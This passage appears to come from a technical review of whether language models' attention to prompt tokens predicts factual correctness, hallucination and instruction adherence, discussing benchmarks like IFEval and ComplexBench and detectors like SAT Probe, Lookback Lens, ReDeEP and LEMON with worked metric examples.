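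None of these checks assesses content, so three bullets of nonsense would pass. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centric language models, adds a minimum standard to IFEval's method. A response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many explicit constraints it meets. This makes sense for comparing products, but it would distort an attention study, because three correct bullets in the wrong language would count as a failure to follow "exactly three" even though the model followed that part.

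Later benchmarks test a wider range of constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench, a harder successor from 2025 with 58 types of constraint, each with its own checking program. The paper also uses FollowBench (2024), whose instructions get harder level by level and include constraints, such as style, that no simple program can check. A strong language model grades those responses.

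### Constraints that depend on one another

IFEval's constraints all apply at once, but real instructions often have conditions and stages. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench to test these. An instruction may ask for several tasks in order, or for different treatment in different cases, and these structures can be nested. Annotators wrote the 1,150 instructions, many of them based on real requests, and other annotators checked them.

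The annotators wrote a yes-or-no question for every constraint and every such structure. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues found that language models graded open-ended questions well but were poor at counting and at checking lengths and keywords. They therefore used programs for those checks and a language model for the other questions.

The final score accounts for which constraints depend on others. Suppose the prompt is "Find the largest loss in the report, then explain its cause in under 50 words", and the model picks the wrong loss but explains it in 40 words. The model is scored on whether it found the right loss, explained a cause and kept to the limit. The answers are no, yes and yes, so the plain average is 2/3. If the last two depend on the first, all three count as failed and the score is 0.

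The lower score is a fair rating of the whole answer, but it is less useful for studying attention because it counts the word limit as broken even though the model kept to it. A researcher who wants to relate attention to adherence can use the separate yes-or-no answers instead.

Conditional instructions also make it harder to mark the right tokens. In "If the report mentions a loss, use three bullets; otherwise write one sentence", both halves state a constraint but only one applies. Li and colleagues pool the tokens of all the constraints in a prompt. If the extractor marks both halves, attention to the half that doesn't apply raises their measure, even when the model is about to follow that half by mistake.

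### Judges, reference texts and probabilities

A simple program can't check an instruction such as "write with a funny tone", so researchers ask people or other language models to judge the output. Zhou and colleagues describe human ratings as slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. A model judge is faster, but its scores depend on how well it can judge. It may also favour longer answers, or the first of two answers.

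A judge that prefers long answers could produce a misleading correlation in an attention study. As a model writes more text, its attention is spread over more tokens, so the average weight on the instruction tends to fall. Lower attention to the instruction would then be correlated with higher ratings, even if attention has no effect on quality.

Some products ask the judge several times. Galileo, which sells AI evaluation software, sends repeated requests to GPT-4o and reports the share of "yes" verdicts as its instruction adherence score. A score of 0.6 from five requests means that three verdicts were positive, not that the response followed 60% of its instructions. If each verdict had an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But all the verdicts come from the same model, which may well repeat the same mistake about a particular response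 in all five.

Agreement between a judge and human raters is a useful check, but the raw percentage can mislead. Two raters who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 85% would give these two raters a kappa of only 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17.

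If a good answer already exists, a program can use it as a reference and compare the output with it. The simplest overlap score is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. If the reference is "Profits fell by 4% in 2025", the answer "Profits rose by 4% in 2025" contains five of the six words and scores 0.83, although it is wrong. "Earnings dropped four per cent last year" can be correct but scores 0. Overlap therefore rewards copying the source regardless of the summary's quality, and copying may itself go with heavy attention to the source.

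Another option is to skip the written answer and record the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct one. For an answer of several tokens, this is the sum over the tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

The log-probability of the correct answer reflects changes too small to alter the output, which may not matter to a user. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20 while a wrong answer stays at 0.60, the log-probability rises by 1.39, but the wrong answer is still the most likely. A rise from 0.45 to 0.51 adds only 0.13 to the log-probability, but if there is only one other possible answer, the correct answer becomes the most likely. The measure also requires a fixed correct text, so it works for a name or a number but not for an instruction such as "exactly three bullet points", which many different texts satisfy.

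Bigoulaeva and colleagues relied mainly on the reciprocal of the answer token's rank among all possible next tokens, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.25 for fourth. They preferred this to the token's raw score because some changes inside a model raise the scores of all tokens.

### Adherence, relevance and correctness

An answer can do well on one standard and badly on another. Suppose a report states that profits fell by 4% last year and that the firm has 200 staff, and the prompt is "By how much did profits fall? Answer in capital letters." The eight possible combinations are easy to write:

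| Answer | Follows the format | Addresses the question | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEY FELL BY 4%. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| THEY FELL BY 9%. | Yes | Yes | No |
| THE FIRM HAS 200 STAFF. | Yes | No | Yes |
| THE FIRM HAS 900 STAFF. | Yes | No | No |
| They fell by 4%. | No | Yes | Yes |
| They fell by 9%. | No | Yes | No |
| The firm has 200 staff. | No | No | Yes |
| The firm has 900 staff. | No | No | No |

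A program that checks for capital letters would pass the first four answers. A program that looks for "4%" would pass the first and fifth, and would score a true but irrelevant sentence no higher than a false one.

Each standard also has its own relevant tokens. The format depends on "in capital letters", the topic on the question, and the figure on one sentence of the report. Attention to "in capital letters" might predict very well whether the format is right without predicting whether the figure is right. A study that correlates this attention with a single overall rating could miss its link to format. ComplexBench's total, for example, combines questions about helpfulness and factuality with questions about format. In practice, models can meet one standard and fail another, as Qi and colleagues found when models satisfied added constraints but got the task itself wrong.

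Bigoulaeva and colleagues wanted to distinguish failure to follow an instruction from lack of knowledge. They gave open-weight OLMo-2 models the same word with different instructions, such as to state an adjective's comparative form or its antonym. Exact-match accuracy credits only the expected answer, so they added instructional accuracy, which credits any answer of a valid type, even a wrong one, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

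In the comparative task, the correct answer for "hot" is "hotter". "Colder" is wrong, but it counts under instructional accuracy because it is still a comparative, while "cold" does not. When the task is to name an animal's typical colour, "blue" for a flamingo also counts because it is a colour. "THEY FELL BY 9%" in the table above is another wrong answer that follows the instruction.

This measure is more informative when the valid type is narrower. For the antonym task, the judge is told to accept any English adjective in its ordinary form, so a model that repeated "hot" would get full credit without trying to find an antonym. Most models scored above 50% on most tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could follow the instructions, but the evidence is stronger for comparatives and colours than for antonyms.

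### Turning attention into one number

With the tokens marked and the outputs scored, the researcher still has to reduce thousands of attention weights to one number per answer. The choice of formula can change even the direction of a result. Take 10 constraint tokens that receive an attention mass of 0.10 in a 100-token context and 0.05 in a 1,000-token context:

| Measure | 100-token context | 1,000-token context |
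|---|---|---|
| Sum (attention mass) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mean per constraint token | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Constraint tokens' share of the context | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mass divided by share | 1 | 5 |

The sum halves, but the ratio of mass to share rises from 1 (an even spread of attention) to 5. If the model breaks the constraint more often in the long context, adherence will correlate positively with the sum but negatively with the ratio in the same data.

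The mean per token is useful for comparing constraints of different lengths. For example, a 20-token format description may have a mass of 0.10 and the two-token constraint "no commas" a mass of 0.04. The description has the larger sum but the smaller mean, 0.005 against 0.020. The maximum, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose, can pick out one decisive word, such as "three", but it can also pick out a preposition that happens to draw attention.

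Li and colleagues average the attention weights over all heads, then over the constraint tokens, the layers and the steps at which the model writes its answer. Averaging over the constraint tokens doesn't correct for the length of the context. If a model writes 400 tokens of reasoning after a 100-token prompt and spreads its attention evenly, the weight on each token falls from 0.010 to 0.002, although the constraint tokens still get as much attention as any others.

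Qi and colleagues correct for length in their constraint attention score. For each head and step, they find T, the smallest set of tokens that together receive at least half of the attention. With C for the set of constraint tokens and N for the number of tokens in the context, the score is

(|T ∩ C| / |T|) / (|C| / N)

Suppose a 100-token context has 10 constraint tokens, and the four highest weights are 0.30 on the first token, 0.10 and 0.08 on two constraint tokens, and 0.07 on a word of the task. The first three add up to only 0.48, so T must include all four. Constraint tokens make up half of T and a tenth of the context, so the score is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

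Attention sinks can reduce this score to 0. This happens if the first token receives 0.60 of a head's attention, because that token then makes up T on its own, however the head divides the other 0.40. Since the first token often takes more than half of the attention, many heads may score 0. The score also tends to rise as the answer grows. Constraints of 50 tokens make up a quarter of a 200-token prompt but only a twentieth of the context after 800 more tokens. If a quarter of T consists of constraint tokens at both points, the score rises from 1 to 5. Scores for good and bad answers are therefore comparable only at similar lengths.

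A researcher must also choose which heads and layers to measure. Li and colleagues average over all of them, and Qi and colleagues use every head in the last four layers. Averaging can hide a large change in a few heads. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,024 heads control the number of bullets and give "exactly three" a mass of 0.50, while the others give it 0.01. If those 10 heads drop to 0.05, the average only drops from 0.0148 to 0.0104. Picking the head that correlates best with adherence can instead find a link that doesn't exist. Even if no head were linked to adherence, about 51 of the 1,024 would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another. Measuring only the last layers is also risky, because earlier layers may already have moved the instruction's information to other tokens.

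The steps that matter depend on the constraint. For "exactly three bullet points", they are probably the ends of bullets, where the model either starts another bullet or stops. A 150-token summary may have only three such steps, so an average over the whole answer consists almost entirely of other steps. A ban on commas applies throughout the answer, and a required opening phrase matters only at the start.

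### Benchmarks with too few failures

Even a well-chosen measure can't correlate strongly with scores that are nearly all the same. Suppose attention values follow a bell curve and completely determine adherence, so that every answer above some threshold satisfies the constraint and every answer below it fails. The ordinary correlation between attention and the pass-or-fail score is then 0.80 if half the answers pass, 0.58 if 90% pass and 0.47 if 95% pass. At a 95% pass rate, only about 27 of IFEval's 541 prompts would produce a failure, and the result would depend largely on those few prompts.

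Comparisons between models have the same problem. In Qi and colleagues' results, the top 10 of 21 models scored between 90.2% and 94.0% on IFEval. The sampling error is about one percentage point, so much of their order could be due to chance. There is probably even less room for newer models to differ.

Researchers can get more failures by using a harder benchmark, such as IFBench, or a weaker model. Li and colleagues plotted attention for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that satisfied only 35.9% of IFEval's constraints in their test. But a weak model may fail because it can't do the task at all, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that such a model may not represent the instruction the way a capable one does.

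Published scores are also a poor substitute for scoring the outputs being studied. Li and colleagues report 63.6% on IFEval for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Qi and colleagues report 80.6% for the same model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the figures are 30.9% and 71.6%. Loose scoring can't explain the lower figures, because Li and colleagues used it and it can't lower a score. Differences in the prompts, or in how the researchers separated the answer from the reasoning, might explain them. The gaps of 17 and 41 points are far larger than the differences between the leading models, so researchers should score the same answers for which they recorded attention.

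## Does attention to the relevant facts predict a correct answer?

Factual questions are a good first test of the hypothesis because a program can check a short answer, such as a year, and the relevant tokens are easy to identify. If a prompt asks only for Michael Jordan's year of birth, the model has to supply the year from its training, and the relevant tokens are the player's name. If the prompt also includes a biography, the relevant tokens are those in the sentence that gives the year. Attention has a different role in each case, so evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

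### Attention to the words of a question

Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. Each constraint consists of the prompt tokens that express it and a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The question about Jordan has one constraint, his name, and its verifier checks the year. A request for a book that Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the publication date, and a correct answer must satisfy both.

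The 10 datasets contain more than 40,000 prompts. In seven of them, each question has one constraint and asks for a basketball player's birth year, a football team's founding year, a film's director, a song's performer, a person's citizenship or mother tongue, or the location of an organisation's headquarters. In the other three, each question has two constraints and asks for books, Nobel laureates from a given city, or words with a given first and last letter. The models were the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, which date from 2023 and are several generations old.

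For each question, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how much the constraint tokens, such as a player's name, contributed to the vector at the last position of the prompt. They used the norm (length) of the weighted value vectors instead of the attention weights alone. On the birth-year questions, accuracy rose with the total contribution across the layers. They also compared a smaller model with a larger one. When the player's name made a relatively large contribution in both models, both usually gave the right year, and when it did so only in the larger model, usually only that model was right.

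They then built a detector called SAT Probe, a logistic regression that takes the attention weight on the constraint from every head in every layer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It has 1,024 inputs for the 7B model and 5,120 for the 70B model. They trained it on part of each dataset, tested it on the rest, and compared it with the language model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

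The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the 70B model on questions with one constraint. Popularity, in the last column, is a measure of how well known the player, team, film or song is:

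| Question | Correct answers | AUROC of SAT Probe | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Team's founding year | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Film's director | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Person's citizenship | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 | No data |
| Headquarters | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | No data |
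| Person's mother tongue | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 | No data |

Across all three models and seven datasets, SAT Probe averages 0.81 and confidence averages 0.80, but which did better depended on the subject of the question. Confidence did better in all 12 comparisons on players, teams, films and songs, while attention did better in all six on citizenship and mother tongue. Attention also scored higher in six of nine comparisons on questions with two constraints, though both detectors were often weak there. A predictor that combined attention and confidence usually did best, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

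For a user, the difference between 0.81 and 0.91 on birth years is considerable. The 70B model got 34% of those questions wrong. Among the fifth of answers rated most reliable, 6% were wrong when SAT Probe did the rating and 1% when confidence was used. Among the fifth rated least reliable, 73% were wrong with SAT Probe and 88% with confidence.

Attention has an advantage over confidence when a question has several parts, because it can be used to predict whether the model will meet each constraint, while confidence is a single number for the whole answer. With the 70B model, SAT Probe scored 0.88 at predicting whether a word would have the right first letter and 0.75 for the last letter. Separate predictions could help someone find out which part of a request the model failed to follow.

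The probe predicted errors about equally well whether it used the attention weight or the norm of the contribution. The two versions scored within 0.05 of each other on every single-constraint dataset, even though attention and contribution differ greatly for attention sinks.

The probe can have a high AUROC even if more attention doesn't go with a correct answer, because a regression can give some heads negative coefficients, so that more attention from them lowers the predicted chance of success. The probe scored 0.98 on mother tongue, so the pattern of attention to a name strongly predicts whether the answer will be right. Perhaps the pattern depends on which language the name comes from, and so on whether the obvious guess will be correct. The evidence that more attention goes with higher accuracy comes from the sorted birth-year questions, which are a much smaller part of the study.

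### What the popularity of a name explains

Models are more accurate about famous people. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured popularity by the number of site links on an entity's page in WikiData, a public database. Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant have more than 90, while the basketball player Gur Shelef has fewer than 10. All three models gave more accurate birth years for players with more links.

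Attention also predicted popularity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the 4,022 players with at least 15 links, fitted a regression on half of them and used it to predict the popularity of the other half from attention weights alone. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 for each model.

A player's fame could also explain the main finding. Famous players appear more often in training text, so the model is more likely to have learned their birth years, and this exposure may change how its attention heads respond to their names. Attention and accuracy would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

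However, attention carried some information that the link count did not. SAT Probe had a higher AUROC than popularity in all 12 comparisons where both were available, by 0.10 on average. The margin varied, and was only 0.01 for the 70B model on questions about founding years. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one probe on all seven single-constraint datasets together, its AUROC on those questions fell to 0.71, below popularity's 0.76.

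Familiarity could explain even the larger margins. The number of site links is a rough proxy for how often a fact appears in the training data, and attention could be a better one. The study also compares a single number with a regression that has at least a thousand inputs and was trained on the outcome it predicts. A more direct test would compare players with the same number of links, or combine popularity and attention in one model and measure how much attention still contributes. The study's combined predictor paired attention with confidence rather than popularity.

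Earlier research that Yuksekgonul and colleagues draw on suggests that MLP layers add stored facts to the vectors at the name's tokens, and attention then carries those facts to the end of the prompt. A small contribution from attention could therefore also mean that the model had few relevant facts stored. If the model never learned Gur Shelef's year of birth, attending more to his name won't supply it. SAT Probe can still warn a user that the answer is doubtful.

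### Attention to evidence in the prompt

When the fact is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall it from training, so familiarity should matter less. But the attention heads divide their attention between the sentence containing the fact and the rest of the text. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether the amount of attention on that sentence predicts a correct answer.

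The task is artificial and very simple. One sentence in the prompt gives a code, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the prompt ends by asking for the river's code. Liu compared four versions of each prompt:

| Version | What surrounds the evidence |
|---|---|
| Short | Nothing |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
| Competing | Sentences of the same form that give codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51 |
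| Masked | Filler that later tokens cannot attend to, although it still counts towards their position numbers |

The last three versions have the same length, with the evidence in the same place. Liu measured the damage as

loss = log (probability of the right code in the short prompt / its probability in the longer one)

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A loss of 1 nat means the probability has fallen by a factor of 2.72.

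Liu measured attention using the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt. In every version, Liu averaged these heads' attention mass from the last prompt token to the evidence. The choice of heads didn't depend on the loss, so it could not inflate the correlation. Liu did not exclude the attention sink.

The softmax formula suggests why neutral text might do little harm. If the evidence scores 10 and a thousand filler tokens score 0 each, the evidence gets 96% of the attention weight, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and the filler adds only 1,000 to the denominator. Adding a single competing token that also scores 10 would reduce the evidence's share to about half.

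The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five models, fit this arithmetic well. At 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers caused a median loss of 0.004 nats. Competing sentences caused a loss of 4.76 nats, which divides the probability of the right code by almost 120. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy stayed at 0.96 or higher with neutral filler but was between 0.11 and 0.21 with competing sentences. OLMo-2-1B was an exception, losing 0.57 nats to neutral filler at 2,048 tokens.

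Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Because Liu drew the nouns at random, some competing prompts contained no such sentences and others contained several. With Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the mean loss was 0.03 nats with none, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. In a separate test, sentences about the codes of other nouns explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss.

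The main analysis covers 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, all with prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Liu fitted a straight line from log(1/a) to the loss, where a is the attention mass on the evidence, and another from the logarithm of the prompt's length. R² is the share of the variance in loss that each line accounts for:

| Model | Mean loss, no rival | Mean loss, at least one rival | R² of attention | R² of length |
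|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.175 | 1.812 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.020 | 2.238 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.022 | 1.381 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.058 | 2.796 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.344 | 3.239 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

An R² of 0.35 to 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 to 0.76, which is strong for a single internal measurement. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention still explained 32% of the variance for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% for Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%.

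The probability of the right answer fell faster than attention did. The slopes ranged from 1.40 to 3.97, but would be 1 if the two were proportional. With Qwen2.5-1.5B's slope of 2.22, halving the attention on the evidence would divide the probability by 4.7.

A straight line describes the relationship only roughly, though. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35, and then it rose steeply. Other models had different thresholds.

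If the prompt gives the river two codes, the wording doesn't indicate which one Liu counts as correct. Dividing the probability evenly between them gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. At 32,768 tokens, the competing prompts contained 50.5 rival codes on average, and an even split among that many gives a loss of about 3.9 nats, most of the 4.76 that Liu observed. The models did worse than an even split, but much of their apparent failure is to be expected when the evidence is contradictory.

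Rivals also draw attention away from the sentence that Liu marked as evidence, so the number of rivals affects both variables in the correlation. Adding the number of rivals as a predictor alongside attention mass raised R² by no more than 0.04. This is consistent with Liu's view that rivals cause harm by taking attention, but also with attention simply reflecting the number of rivals. In prompts without a rival, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. There was little loss to explain in those prompts, but they are also the only ones with an unambiguous right answer.

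The comparison with length is also somewhat lopsided, because the main analysis covers only a fourfold range of lengths, which limits how much variance length could explain. Liu states that the evidence is "predictive, not causal", because the study recorded attention and loss in the same run and never changed the attention to test the effect. The study also used one synthetic task and small models.

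### The dispute over length

Liu's conclusion that length does little harm contradicts an earlier result. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could already solve and inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question. The problems came from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, plus a task in which the model is given the values of 50 variables and must add three of them.

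Du and colleagues first checked that the models could still find the information by asking them to recite it word for word. With a 30,000-token prompt, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without an error. But its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%, so a model can evidently find and copy a fact and still fail to use it.

The inserted text in that experiment came from essays, which might have distracted the models. Du and colleagues therefore replaced it with spaces and, in a final test, masked it so that no later token could attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell on all four tasks in both open-weight models tested, by 20 to 50 percentage points for Llama and 8 to 34 for Mistral-7B.

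The masked result is hard to reconcile with the attention hypothesis. With the irrelevant tokens masked, the model can attend only to the information and the question, as in the short prompt. If a high attention mass on relevant tokens were enough for a good answer, accuracy should not have fallen.

Liu objects that masking adds another problem. Masked tokens keep their position numbers, so the information might be at position 100 and the question at position 30,100, with nothing in between that the model can attend to. Such gaps don't occur in training, so the harm may come from the gap rather than from the length of the prompt.

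To test this, Liu put the same filler in the same positions and either masked it or left it visible. At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the code task by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. If length itself were the cause, both versions should have lowered accuracy equally. The size of the effect varies. For the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking worsened the result by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

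This is a convincing objection to using the masking experiment to measure the effect of length, at least for finding a fact, but it doesn't undermine the rest of Du and colleagues' evidence. Visible spaces also caused losses, including 48 points for Llama on the sums and 30 for Mistral on GSM8K. Moving the information next to the question didn't prevent these losses, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

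Liu's MMLU results are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked text and 36.0% when it was visible spaces. Visible neutral text did little harm at that length, but Liu reports no MMLU results for it at greater lengths. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points, and nobody knows how much of that loss would have occurred if the same text had been visible.

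The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Du and colleagues link the losses to the positions that models see in training, and Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning. They still disagree about how much ordinary, irrelevant text harms a model's performance when it has to reason about a fact rather than repeat it.

Shortening the prompt can't show whether competition for attention or length itself causes errors, because it reduces both. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recital. Its accuracy on GSM8K problems with 26,250 inserted tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) cut irrelevant material from BABILong, a test that hides the facts of a reasoning problem in long texts. Reducing the text to a quarter of its length raised the score of Haiku, Anthropic's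 small model, from 0.196 to 0.279. Larger models, including GPT-5.5, already scored near the maximum, so evidence from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters may overstate the problem for the largest ones.

### Detecting answers that the source does not support

In real use, the relevant fact is often somewhere in a long article, and the model writes several sentences about it. Several detectors try to find contextual hallucinations, which are statements that the source doesn't support, by checking how much the model attended to the source as it wrote them.

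Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare each head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer so far. For one head at one step,

lookback ratio = mean weight on prompt tokens / (mean weight on prompt tokens + mean weight on answer tokens)

Suppose a 500-token prompt receives 0.60 of a head's attention and the 50 tokens already written receive 0.40. The mean attention per token is 0.0012 for the prompt and 0.008 for the written tokens, so the ratio of the prompt mean to the sum of both means is 0.13. If the split changes to 0.80 and 0.20, the ratio rises to 0.29. Using means corrects for the growing length of the answer. However, the formula counts the first token, which is the attention sink, as part of the prompt, so attention to that token also raises the ratio.

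The detector, Lookback Lens, is a logistic regression on each head's ratio, averaged over a stretch of the answer. Chuang and colleagues trained it on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and its labels matched human labels for 97% of 70 sampled summaries. About half of the summaries contained an error.

They compared the detector with one that reads the model's hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream, at the 28th of the 32 layers. The table gives AUROC when each detector had to judge either passages whose boundaries were marked in advance or every stretch of eight tokens:

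| Detector | Trained on | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | Eight-token stretches, same task | Eight-token stretches, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states | Questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states | Summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

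With marked passages, attention predicts unsupported statements well, even on a task that the detector hasn't seen. A monitor that runs while a model is writing has no marked passages, and in that more realistic setting the score on a new task is 0.66. This is better than the score from hidden states, but still much closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

Chuang and colleagues also used Lookback Lens to choose between continuations. At each step, the model generated eight candidates of eight tokens and kept the one the detector scored as most likely to be factual. On 1,000 articles from another news dataset, this raised the share of summaries without an unsupported claim from 49.0% to 58.6%. With the hidden-state detector, the share was 48.9%, so generating several candidates was not enough by itself. The gain on question answering was smaller (71.2% to 74.2%), and the hidden-state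 detectors did almost as well.

This experiment comes close to the stricter version of the test because all eight candidates continue the same text. But their wording differs, and a phrase copied from the article may both draw attention back to the article and be more likely to be true. In that case, the detector would partly be favoring copied phrases.

A model can also attend to the right passage and still write something else. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. For a given attention head, they took the 10% of the document's tokens that received the most attention and measured how similar those tokens' final vectors were to the vector of the token being written. Low similarity can mean that the head attended to the wrong tokens, or that it attended to the right ones but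 their information didn't reach the output.

In LLaMA-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher average scores for truthful answers than for unsupported ones. Sun and colleagues examined why scores were low and concluded that the model loses information its heads have attended to more often than it fails to attend to it. They also found that late MLP layers changed the model's predictions more in unsupported answers, which they interpret as stored knowledge overriding the document. If they are right, a detector that measures only the amount of attention will miss many errors.

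Their detector, ReDeEP, combines the similarity score with a measure of the MLP layers' influence. Across three LLaMA models, its better version reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, a dataset of human-labeled answers, and 0.74 to 0.84 on a second dataset. On RAGTruth, it only slightly outperformed the best alternative for two of the three models (0.75 against 0.73 and 0.82 against 0.81). Some of the alternatives don't use attention.

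A detector is harder to transfer to another model than to another task. Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map between the 7B model's 1,024 heads and the 13B model's 1,600, then applied the 7B model's detector to the 13B model. With marked passages, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for a detector trained on the 13B model.

Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, show why heads in the same position don't match across models. They computed the lookback ratios for a hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models had heads with a clear signal, but the correlation between heads in the same position in the two models was 0.04. This low correlation makes sense because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the parameters applied to their outputs, leaves the model's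 calculations unchanged.

Their detector, LEMON, therefore gives the same result whatever the order of the heads. They trained it on answers from some models and tested it on answers from others, using 16 models and six datasets. It outperformed every alternative at detecting both hallucinations and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, by up to 14 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). Attention therefore seems to carry some of the same information about unsupported answers in many models, though in different heads. How much is shared is hard to tell, because LEMON also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, which are a form of confidence.

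## Does attention to an instruction predict that it will be followed?

In the factual tests, the relevant tokens stated the answer or named its subject. An instruction such as "do not use any commas" contains nothing for the model to copy, and it often rules out what the model would otherwise have written. Attention to an instruction may therefore predict the outcome less reliably than attention to a fact does. There is also less evidence on instructions, and it is mixed.

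Instructions affect attention. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared three models' attention on the same sentences with and without an instruction attached. The models were LLaMA, an early open-weight model, and Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. The instruction changed attention in all three. In the deeper layers, the change faded in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. This suggests that training a model to follow instructions makes its late layers more sensitive to them, but it doesn't show which of a single model's answers will comply, which would require scoring the answers.

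### Written reasoning and neglected constraints

The main evidence for a link comes from an experiment on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once with a request to reason step by step and once without. The models always picked the most probable next token, so chance did not affect the comparison. Reasoning lowered the scores of all but one model on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. These are some of the results, as the percentage of constraints satisfied:

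| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |

Llama-3-8B had the largest drop on IFEval, 16 points, but lost less than one point on ComplexBench. The problem also affects some stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points on IFEval, though its successor lost almost nothing.

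Li and colleagues then read the cases where reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning often helped with formats such as valid JSON and with odd wording requirements. It hurt when a model planned the content at length and overlooked a simple rule such as a word limit, or when the model added an unrequested explanation or translation.

Reasoning before answering can make a model follow instructions less well, which looks like inattention. To test this, researchers compared the average attention weight per constraint token in answers given directly and answers given after reasoning, leaving out the reasoning itself. The attention drop is the direct answer's value minus the value for the answer after reasoning. It was positive in most cases, and larger on average where reasoning had made adherence worse than where it had improved it, particularly in the early and middle layers.

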